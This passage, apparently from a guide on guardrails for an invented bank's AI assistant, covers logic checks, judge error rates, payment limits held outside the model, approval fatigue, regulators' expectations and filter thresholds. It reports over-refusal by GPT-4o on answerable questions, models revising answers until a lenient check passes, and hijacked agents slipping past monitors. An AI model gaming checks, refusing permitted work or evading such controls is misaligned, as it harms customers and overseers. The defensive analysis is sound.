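The fee software can apply a one-refund-a-year rule with a few lines of code. Policies with many conditions and exceptions are harder to program by hand, so several research teams now have a language model translate them into formal logic. A solver, which is a program, then works out what follows from the rules.

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) used this method at IBM. One model translated each policy once. For each question, another model only extracted facts, such as the weight of a bag, and the solver worked out the result. The table compares this method with putting the whole policy in the prompt, across four models.

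| Task | Whole policy in the prompt | Logic and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline fares and baggage fees | 1–38% correct | 61–100% correct |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

With the solver, the three larger models got 94% to 100% of the airline questions right and used about a tenth as many tokens. All four models got the same tax score, which suggests that the translated rules were at fault, since better fact extraction made no difference. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. Logic did not consistently help with workplace conduct, where the hard part is judging what a description means.

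AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which use logic to test an answer that a model has already written. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The answer is valid if the policy's rules and the facts given in the conversation together imply its conclusion, and invalid if they imply that the conclusion is false. If they imply neither, ARc returns one scenario in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong.

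For Maria, *M* includes the limit of one refund in twelve months, *P* includes the refund in June, and *C* is that the bank owes her £30. *M* and *P* imply that *C* is false, so the draft is invalid. If the June refund were missing from the conversation, the solver could not determine whether *C* is true, but its two scenarios would show that the answer depends on earlier refunds, which the bank's software could then look up.

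The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into logic. ARc has three language models translate each answer separately, and in its strictest setting it approves an answer only if all three translations agree. *FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes testing a translation against a separate grammatical analysis of the sentence, and giving no verdict when the comparison is inconclusive. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns a policy into a precise specification, then writes checking code and a proof that the code meets the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the policy, so a person still has to compare the two.

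### How often the checks are wrong

AWS tested ARc on 563 answers to questions about official documents, running each three times. Across these 1,689 runs, ARc approved only 10 of the 558 wrong answers, but also only 169 of the 1,131 correct ones, or 14.9%. The headline figure of 99.4% "soundness" is one minus the share of all decisions that were approvals of wrong answers (1 − 10/1,689), so a check that approved nothing would score 100%.

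AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the strictest setting of the company's own paper, 42.4% of decisions were right. The two figures may come from different tests, but a buyer who read only the announcement would not expect the check to withhold approval from most correct answers.

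The next table counts any answer that a check did not approve as flagged.

| Check | Test material | Who ran the test | Wrong answers caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores | RAGTruth | Independent researcher (Sinha) | 95% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | HaluEval | Independent researcher (Sinha) | 67% | 7% |
| GPT-5 as judge | Korean finance | KAIST and KakaoBank | 78% | 11% |
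| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Korean finance | KAIST and KakaoBank | 80% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Korean finance | KAIST and KakaoBank | 84% | 11% |
| HalluGuard | RAGTruth, single claims | Its developers | 78% | 9% |
| ARc, strictest setting | Official documents | Its vendor, AWS | 98% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | Official documents | AWS, vendor of a rival check | 91% | 45% |
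| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between repeated answers | Official documents | AWS, vendor of a rival check | 79% | 14% |

Of the independently tested judges in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right most often, but it missed 16% of the errors and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound answers. ARc misses far fewer errors, but no outside test in the table confirms its figures. AWS also created the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and its researchers acknowledge that real errors may look different.

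ARc improves when people correct its rules. After people spent several hours correcting its version of Ryanair's refund policy, it approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from 2. Eighteen wrong answers are too few to establish that the error rate is very low. In making the corrections, people also found that the policy was unclear about whether a passenger could get a refund after taking a flight that left five hours late, which only the airline could resolve.

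An and colleagues recommend letting a model revise its answer using ARc's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Repeated revision is risky with a more lenient check, because the model may eventually produce wording that passes. In another experiment, 14 questions had no answer in the source. After up to ten revisions, three of the rival checks had approved an answer to every question, while ARc had approved an answer to one.

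ARc takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it works only in US English, needs the complete answer and reports its findings without blocking anything, so the deployer's software has to act on them. ARc also ignores facts for which the policy has no variable. If the bank's rules had no variable for earlier refunds, ARc could approve Maria's £30.

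### When the source itself is wrong

Maria's draft is wrong under the current policy, but the cause of the error determines which check catches it. In the first case, retrieval finds the current policy and the model misreads it. In the second, retrieval finds last year's version, which allowed a refund every time. In the third, retrieval finds the policy on duplicate fees, under which the bank refunds any fee it took twice.

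| Check | Right document | Out-of-date document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm filter | Misses the error | Misses it | Misses it |
| Grounding check | Should catch it, if it also sees the June refund | Misses it, because the old policy supports the promise | May miss it, unless it asks whether the document covers this fee |
| Code that checks the document's version and scope | Misses it, because the document is correct | Catches it | Catches it |
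| Logic check with current rules | Should catch it | Should catch it | Should catch it |
| Template chosen by up-to-date fee software | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |

The last two checks work in all three cases because they do not rely on the document the model read. But a logic check built from last year's policy would approve the promise. The same happens if the bank changes its policy and nobody updates the fee software. Whoever owns the policy should therefore have to update every copy before a change takes effect.

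Working from the wrong documents is a common problem. In the Korean field test, the chatbot answered without the necessary information in 65 cases, which made up 29% of its confirmed hallucinations. A grounding check therefore has to test whether the source answers the customer's question, as well as whether it contains statements similar to the chatbot's.

### Why a disclaimer does not cure a wrong promise

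Many companies add a notice that their chatbot can make mistakes. To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation against Air Canada, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The main effect of a notice is that it may make reliance less reasonable. It does not make the statement true or show that the company took care.

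The ruling gives companies little reason to rely on such notices. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct page, but that did not protect Air Canada. The ruling leaves open whether a contract term could have protected the airline, since it did not produce one. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other legal scholars, Low (2024) asked whether such a term would survive scrutiny in Canada when the customer is a consumer.

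The case also has limited authority because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. The journal still considers it a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do, and advises them to warn customers of a tool's limitations and train it to give accurate results.

Regulators can set a higher standard than the law on misrepresentation. The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires financial firms to put their customers' needs first, as Lathia explains. A bank that leaves its customers to find the assistant's mistakes would struggle to show that it puts their needs first.

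A general notice is also of little practical use, because it would appear on right and wrong answers alike and so could not help Maria tell them apart. A specific statement such as "I can't confirm whether you qualify for this refund" is more useful, because it replaces the promise. If a wrong promise reaches her, paying the £30 will probably cost the bank less than disputing it.

### Refusing or handing over to staff

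When the evidence for an answer is weak, the assistant can decline to answer or pass the conversation to staff. Telling the model to admit when it does not know does not work reliably. Cho and colleagues had two models answer 404 questions from their test. By an automatic judge's count, GPT-4o refused to answer 186 times when the documents contained the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 3 times. Gemini gave 44 answers that the documents could not support, and GPT-4o gave 14.

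The decision should therefore rest on a separate check, but that check can fail too. The commercial models in the study often marked justified refusals as errors. If a bank sends every flagged reply back for another attempt, its assistant could replace a correct "I don't know" with an invented answer. Fixed refusal messages should either skip the grounding check or be checked only for whether the information was available.

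Handing conversations over to staff also costs money. Suppose 5,000 of the invented bank's daily conversations concern refunds, and a logic check approves 45.5% of the correct answers, as ARc did with the corrected Ryanair policy. Even if every answer were correct, the bank would hand over about 2,700 conversations a day. At two minutes each, that is 91 hours of work, or about 11 full-time employees. The bank would do better to use its fee software for routine cases and hand over only those the software can't resolve.

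Some conversations need a person even when the answer is certain. Lathia describes three customers who all ask for a bank statement. One needs proof of address, one wants to file a complaint, and one is about to be evicted. The bank has to record the complaint, and the customer facing eviction may need a specialist team. His company's software checks every message for signs of cases like the last two and interrupts the assistant when it finds one.

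Staff should receive the customer's question, the draft, the documents behind it and the claim that failed the check. Otherwise they may answer only the question they are asked. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada before the trip and learned the approximate fare from an employee, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against claiming that fare after travel.

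## Limiting what the system may do with money and accounts

An assistant that can make payments can lose the invented bank's money directly, whereas a wrong promise loses money only if a customer acts on it. The assistant can also repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone reads the log. The bank therefore needs limits that hold even when the model is wrong or an attacker is steering it.

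### Why the limits belong outside the model

The bank could write "Never refund more than £50" in the system prompt. The model would usually comply, but a persistent customer or a hidden instruction may get it to break the rule. Code that blocks any refund over £50 works the same way whatever anyone typed.

The model should only propose actions, using tool calls such as a request to refund PAYMENT-2 as a duplicate fee. A separate program with its own rules then permits or refuses each request. Only that program should have the login for the payment system, because a model with the login could bypass the rules. The program should also check facts itself, so if a tool call includes the words "approved by a manager", it has to find that approval in the staff system. A misled model can write those words when no manager has approved anything.

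Amer and colleagues proved that such a program can enforce any rule whose violations an algorithm can recognise. An algorithm can easily check amounts, dates and account numbers, but not whether a customer deserves a goodwill refund. A £50 limit therefore caps the loss from an undeserved refund but will still let through one of £49.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published a design of this kind with financial and technology companies on 3 July 2026. It is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that stand between an agent's decision and its execution:

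- An identity check confirms that the proposal comes from a registered agent.
- A rulebook holds the institution's policies, legal requirements, product rules and any instructions from the customer.
- A "disposition engine" compares the proposal with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, execute or observe.
- A log records each decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

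At the invented bank, the engine would execute Maria Keller's £12 refund for a duplicate fee, escalate an £80 refund to staff, and deny a second refund for a failed payment within twelve months. "Observe" means the action goes ahead but the system flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore.

Each proposal includes the agent's intended action, the reason for it, and the evidence behind it. A misled model can write a convincing reason, so the bank should check the evidence against its own records and keep the reason for later review.

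An institution can have the agent produce this record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway suits a bank that rents its model, because a call without a proper record still has to pass through it. The gateway works only if the agent has no other route to the payment software.

### Giving the model few tools

The principle of least access is to give a system only the tools and records its task requires. The invented bank can apply this principle to individual fields within each tool, so the model chooses as little as possible.

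| Tool | What the model chooses | What the bank's software fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Look up fees | The month | The customer, taken from the login session |
| Refund a fee | One fee from that customer's list, and a reason | The amount, and the account that paid the fee |
| Hand over to staff | The team, and a summary of the problem | The customer's records and the conversation |

The refund tool has no destination field, so an attacker who takes control of the model cannot use the tool to pay a stranger. The assistant also has no tool for transferring money to other people, changing a customer's address or raising its own limits. A bank that gave the assistant a general payment tool for flexibility would have to block each of these misuses separately.

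Access can also depend on the conversation. Only 5,000 of the 100,000 daily conversations concern refunds, so the other 95% don't need the refund tool. The bank could use a classifier to select which conversations get the tool, but a customer can mislead a classifier. Requiring the customer to log in first is more reliable.

*Frontier and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, says that the implications of agents depend on their access and the controls around them, as well as on the model's abilities. A bank can therefore switch to a more capable model without giving it more power over accounts.

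### Limits per case, customer and day

The invented bank lets its assistant refund up to £50 a case, £100 a customer a month and £20,000 a day in total. Suppose every other guardrail fails on the same day: the model proposes refunds in every conversation, the fee software accepts them all and no employee notices. After 400 refunds of £50, the program refuses the next one, so the bank loses at most £20,000 that day. The monthly limit means that £20,000 must be spread across at least 200 customers.

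The next table shows how much depends on the daily total, assuming each of the day's 100,000 conversations is with a different customer who has not yet had a refund that month.

| Limits in force | Most the bank can lose in a day | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| £50 a case | No fixed maximum | One conversation stuck in a loop, with a refund every second, would cost £4.32 million |
| £50 a case, £100 a customer a month | £10 million | 100,000 customers each receive two refunds of £50 |
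| Both of these, and £20,000 a day in total | £20,000 | 400 refunds of £50 |

Without the limit on the daily total, the bank could lose 500 times as much, even though each refund looks modest. Even if only the 5,000 conversations about refunds went wrong, it could lose £500,000.

The £20,000 maximum holds only if the program counts refunds correctly. A total that resets at midnight allows £20,000 just before midnight and another £20,000 just after, so the program should count the previous 24 hours instead. Simultaneous requests can also break the limit. If the assistant has already refunded £19,950 and two requests for £50 arrive together, the program may check both against the old total and approve them. It has to check the total and reserve the money in one step that no other request can interrupt. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* reports a comparable fault at a brokerage whose system let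 a customer enter one more order beyond the credit limit before blocking the account.

The model can also refund a customer twice by retrying. If the payment software makes a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the model may try again. The program should give each fee a unique reference and refuse a second refund with the same reference.

The daily total does not limit a loss that goes unnoticed for days. At £20,000 a day, the bank would lose £600,000 in 30 days. If ordinary refunds come to about £6,000 a day, an alert at £10,000 would give staff a chance to investigate while half of the total remains. The alert would also help because a fault or an attacker can use up the total by mid-morning, leaving customers with genuine claims to wait for staff. The bank needs people to take over those cases.

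Nor does the total cover losses other than refunds, such as compensation for a disclosed account balance.

### The rules for automated trading

Trading firms have long needed such limits because their software can send orders faster than anyone can read them. Limits on single orders are not enough: in 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, two years earlier. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The EU's counterpart, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by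 algorithm. The table compares the two rules and adds what the invented bank could do. The US text is from the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011).

| Control | US rule | EU regulation | The bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and size | Reject orders outside set price or size limits | Block orders outside a price range or above a maximum value or volume | £50 a case |
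| Total exposure | Reject orders that would exceed credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm | Set market and credit risk limits that suit the firm's capital and strategy | £100 a customer a month, £20,000 a day |
| Repetition | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Cap the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | One refund per fee, and a pause after an unusual run of refunds |
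| Who may trade | Admit only approved people and accounts, and block restricted securities | Block orders from traders without permission for that instrument | Logged-in customers, registered agents |
| Testing before use | No explicit duty | Test new systems and substantial updates away from live trading | Tests on invented accounts |
| Cancelling everything | No explicit duty | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once | Cancel all pending refunds |
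| Regular review | Review yearly, with certification by the chief executive | Assess and validate yearly, with approval by senior management | A yearly test of every limit |

The US rule puts more weight on who controls the limits. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over them. It can use a written contract to hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer and is better placed to make them, but the original broker remains responsible. It cannot hand over the financial limits in this way. Surveillance staff must also receive reports immediately after trades.

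FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that firms still set unreasonable capital limits for trading desks and unreasonable daily limits for customers. It also criticises firms that rely on a supplier's tools without understanding them, or let an exchange set the limits without their input. The invented bank would make a similar mistake if it adopted whatever refund cap came with its supplier's software.

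The EU regulation requires a firm to establish, before it deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must then start with preset limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. Each year it must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

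Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel all its orders, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to cancel only the orders of a single trader, desk or client. It must know which algorithm and which trader sent each order, because otherwise it might have to stop all its trading to stop one faulty algorithm.

Article 15 lets firms send an order that a limit has blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk-management staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This is a good model for the bank because it allows an exception without raising the limit for everyone.

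These rules are designed for orders that traders express in numbers. A refund request also includes a reason in ordinary language, which a price range can't check. The numerical limits are easy to apply to an AI assistant, but other software or staff must judge the reason.

### Delaying steps that are hard to undo

A cancellation function works only on payments that have not gone through. Once a refund reaches the customer, the bank may have to ask for it back, and a transfer to another bank may be impossible to recover. Delaying a payment allows more time to cancel it.

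Suppose the bank holds unusual refunds for four hours, and an employee learns of a fault from an alert two hours after it begins. The employee can still cancel all the refunds held since then. If the bank paid refunds instantly, the money refunded in those two hours would be gone. The delay helps only if a person or an automated check looks for faults during it, so holding payments overnight without monitoring only postpones the loss.

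Delays burden customers who need the money at once, and £30 may matter a great deal to someone who has just missed a payment. The bank can credit small refunds to the customer's own account immediately and hold only those that would be hard to recover or that fit a suspicious pattern. If the bank later lets the assistant change contact details, it should hold the change and notify the customer at the old address or phone number. An attacker who could change both at once would also receive the warning.

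### Why approval by staff often fails

Refunds above £50 go to an employee. If these make up 500 of the 5,000 daily refund requests and each takes two minutes, they need about 17 hours of work a day, or two full-time employees. Having staff approve all 5,000 would take 167 hours and about 21 employees. Staff might also miss more of the bad requests, because people who see mostly acceptable ones become poor at spotting the exceptions.

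Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* by having volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. If the same rates applied to 5,000 refund requests of which 50 were wrong, reviewers would approve 15 of the wrong ones, compared with three or four at the 7% rate. Reading a request differs from searching a picture, so the calculation shows only how serious the effect could be.

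Clinicians responding to computer alerts make decisions more like those of a bank employee. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unhelpful, so overriding them was often right, but the habit can carry over to the alerts that matter. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that primary-care clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

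Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to keep reading them closely.

Asking staff for approval less often is the most direct remedy. The program can decide routine cases by rule and send staff only those that are large, unusual or unclear. Prudentia, the Microsoft design, also reduces approval requests by steering its planning model away from actions that need them.

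The bank should also show reviewers the fee, the earlier refunds and the policy directly from its own records, because a misled model's summary may leave out the fact that matters. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the model's recommendation. An approval should cover one exact amount and one account, so that the assistant cannot alter the payment afterwards. If nobody responds in time, the system should leave the money where it is.

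To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, the bank can mix invented bad requests into the real ones. If a reviewer approves 6 of 20 invented requests, the bank has measured a 30% miss rate and can respond before a real loss. These tests may also help reviewers catch more bad requests. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. The payment software must recognise the test requests and never pay them.

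Even an attentive reviewer can be fooled, so refunds approved by staff need their own daily limit. Otherwise the £20,000 limit covers only the assistant's small refunds, and a tired employee can approve larger ones without any cap.

### What regulators expect of financial agents

A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. "Autonomy" can cover anything from drafting a report to moving money, so the 93% figure is little help in estimating how many agents can cause a direct loss.

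The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.

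The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank has to work out how to recognise these agents, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability it would take on if it did.

According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA describes several ways consumers can give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. The evidence on habitual approval favours preset limits for small, routine payments, provided they include a cap on total spending. A customer who has to approve every bus fare may stop reading the requests before a large one arrives.

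The Mills Review, a report on AI for the FCA, recommends that consumers be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority", according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. When a consumer revokes an agent's authority, the program that permits payments should block the agent's payments. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable, because it may not follow the instruction.

Singapore's regulator, MAS, is more cautious for now about customers' own agents. *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (Goh, 2026) reports that Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, advised consumers in a speech on 19 November not to share their logins with agents because the safeguards are insufficient. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank cannot tell whether it is dealing with the agent or the customer, so it cannot apply a lower limit to the agent.

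MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol to solve this. A bank would use it to learn an agent's identity, whom the agent represents, what authority and instructions it has, and how reliable it is. The bank could then set terms for that agent and give it a separate secure channel. MAS will also set up a trial environment for agents that manage companies' cash and make payments with digital money. In the cash-management trials, companies would set their agents' mandates, and banks would set their own controls and decide on what terms to accept each instruction.

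None of this gives the invented bank a figure for its refund limits. SAFR leaves each institution to set its own rules, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the UK's FCA would consider whether payments made by agents require new regulation.

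Liability is also unsettled. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the biggest issues include consent to multiple transactions and who is responsible for erroneous or fraudulent ones, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If Maria's agent claims a refund she never requested, the bank will need to show what she authorised, what the agent asked for and which rule let the payment through. It should record all three from the start, and count the agent's refunds towards the same £100 monthly limit as her own.

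## Setting the thresholds of a filter

A filter's threshold is the score, between 0 and 1, at which it starts to block. Choosing a threshold is harder than setting the bank's refund limit, because anyone can see what a £50 limit allows. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more customers who did nothing wrong.

### Detection rate, false positive rate and precision

Three figures describe a filter at a given threshold:

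- Detection rate = violations blocked ÷ all violations
- False positive rate = acceptable conversations blocked ÷ all acceptable conversations
- Precision = violations blocked ÷ all conversations blocked

Suppose the invented bank's filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It stops 450 of the 500 daily conversations that break a rule and misses the other 50. It also blocks 995 of the 99,500 acceptable ones. Its precision is 450 ÷ 1,445, or 31%, so more than two-thirds of its blocks are mistakes.

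Precision is this low because violations are rare. If *v* is the share of conversations that break a rule, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = *vd* ÷ (*vd* + (1 − *v*)*f*)

When *v* is very small, *f* matters much more than *d*. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% at the same detection rate would leave about 100 wrong blocks a day and raise precision to 82%. Catching every violation while the false positive rate stayed at 1% would raise precision only to 33%.

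This effect often doesn't show up in published tests because their test sets contain so many violations. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One detector they trained caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If half the sessions were attacks, 80% of its alerts would be right. At an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% would be right, and at the bank's rate of 0.5%, about 2%.

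Precision also depends on how many harmless sessions resemble attacks. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless ones that resembled attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. At the bank, harmless sessions that resemble attacks include questions about how fraud works or how funds differ, so the bank's estimate of precision depends on how often customers ask them.

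### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

A bank can raise precision by blocking only the most blatant violations, but it then misses the rest. To choose a threshold, it has to compare the cost of a wrong block with the cost of a missed violation. Suppose a wrong block costs £2 in staff time and inconvenience to the customer, and a missed piece of investment advice costs £38 on average in complaints and compensation.

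Let *p* be the probability that a conversation breaks the rule, *c*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a wrong block and *c*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a missed violation. Passing the conversation has an expected cost of *p* × *c*<sub>FN</sub>, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>FP</sub>. Blocking is cheaper when the first amount exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

*p* > *c*<sub>FP</sub> ÷ (*c*<sub>FP</sub> + *c*<sub>FN</sub>)

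Here the threshold is 2 ÷ 40, or 5%, so the bank should block even some conversations that are probably acceptable. For mild rudeness, which might cost £3 if missed, the threshold would be 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. A threshold of 50% is right only if both errors cost the same, but many filters use 0.5 by default. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, found that two of the models had their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1.

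The next table compares two thresholds for the bank's filter, assuming that all 500 violations are investment advice. The higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% but also cuts the detection rate to 70%.

| Setting | Violations missed | Wrong blocks | Precision | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 0 | – | £19,000 |
| Higher threshold | 150 | 100 | 78% | £5,900 |
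| Lower threshold | 50 | 995 | 31% | £3,890 |

The lower threshold is better despite its poor precision. It adds about 1,000 blocks to those made at the higher threshold, and 100 of these (10%) are right. Blocking is worthwhile when more than 5% of the added blocks are right.

Few banks know these costs exactly, but a rough range is still useful. If a missed violation costs between £18 and £98, the threshold lies between 10% and 2%. The bank should also count the harm a wrong block does to the customer, such as a delay in reporting a stolen card, or it will set the threshold too low.

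### Checking that scores are probabilities

The cost rule works only if the filter's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. For example, about 5% of the conversations that score about 0.05 should break the rule that the filter enforces.

To check this, the bank has reviewers label a sample of conversations without seeing the scores. It then groups the conversations by score and compares each group's average score with the share of violations that reviewers found. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose 800 conversations have an average score of 0.01 and 1% of them are violations, while another 200 have an average score of 0.30 and 10% are violations. The gaps are 0 and 20 percentage points, so the error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. The error is small even though the second group's average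 score is three times its share of violations. Since most of the bank's conversations would score near zero, the bank should check calibration separately for scores around its threshold.

Guard models are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found average calibration errors above 10% even for two of the better models it tested, and several models were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts. Accurate classifiers can also be poorly calibrated. The word-based classifier in Chen's cascade was right on 95% of legal questions but had a calibration error of 13%, compared with 1% for the larger model.

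Developers can sometimes fix this easily by adjusting a single number that spreads out or compresses all the scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), this cut one guard model's error from 4.3% to 1.5%. It would not have worked for a guard model that wrote out its reasoning first, because 99.8% of that model's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, which left no useful range for setting a threshold. When the test allowed only 1% false positives, that model kept about a tenth of its detection rate.

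A filter calibrated on a balanced test set, in which half the texts are violations, will greatly overestimate the risk in live traffic. The bank can correct for this using odds, the probability of a violation divided by the probability of none. The odds of a violation are 1 to 1 in the balanced set and 1 to 199 in the bank's traffic, so the bank divides the odds implied by each score by 199. A score of 0.5 then means a 0.5% probability of a violation. To reach the 5% threshold, a conversation needs a score of about 0.91. This correction assumes that violations are rarer in live traffic but otherwise similar to those in the test. The bank should confirm this with its own labelled conversations.

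If the bank has too few labelled violations for this, it can at least control how often the filter blocks legitimate replies. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) ranked 192 legitimate replies by score and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest, so that the filter would flag at most three of them, or under 2%. This method doesn't show how many violations the filter will catch.

A threshold can also stop working when the system around it changes. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools their detector had learned, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Adding new tools to an assistant could cause a similar problem. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes whose threshold stays fixed while the model they read is updated. It classes a probe as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles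 or at least halves. A halved rate can mean that all the scores have dropped, so the probe also misses more violations.

### Adding a second filter

Suppose the bank adds a second filter that also catches 90% of violations and blocks a conversation when either filter flags it. If their misses are independent, the second filter catches 90% of what the first one misses. Together they miss 10% × 10%, or 1%, and catch 99%. If the second filter catches only half of what the first misses, the two together catch 95%.

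In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested AI models as judges on 560 actions by AI agents that a check should have blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. Instead, both missed 5.2%, so the second judge caught only about half of what the first had missed. Using judges from different companies brought no clear benefit.

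Pairing a judge with a set of fixed text patterns worked much better. The pattern filter missed 13.4% of the actions by itself, but with one of the judges it missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also found that a filter's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to other filters. Extra patterns cut the pattern filter's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

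These results come from prepared examples, and nobody was adapting attacks to get past both checks. The patterns also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field they were not written for. The bank has reason to pair a guard model with a different kind of check, but it should measure how many violations both checks miss.

Wrong blocks also add up across filters. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of acceptable conversations, and rarely the same ones, together they wrongly block nearly 2%.

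| Arrangement | Violations caught | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| Either filter can block, second catches half of the first's misses | 475 | 1,980 | 19% |
| Either filter can block, independent misses | 495 | 1,980 | 20% |

At the costs assumed earlier, the second filter isn't worth adding in either case. It catches at most 45 more violations, which saves £1,710, but its 985 extra wrong blocks cost £1,970. The bank could raise both thresholds, or block only what both filters flag. Requiring both flags would nearly eliminate wrong blocks if the filters make them independently. But if the two filters together catch 95% of violations, both flag only 85%, so the bank would miss 75 violations a day instead of the 50 it misses with one filter.

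### Responses between passing and blocking

The bank's rule on investment advice already provides for a warning or a handover to staff in some cases. A filter can use these and two other responses when a score is doubtful.

| Response | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Add that a comparison of two products is not a recommendation | The customer may ignore it |
| Rewrite | Remove the sentence that says which fund suits the customer | The new answer needs another check |
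| Ask | "Would you like to know how funds work, or which one to choose?" | An attacker gets another attempt |
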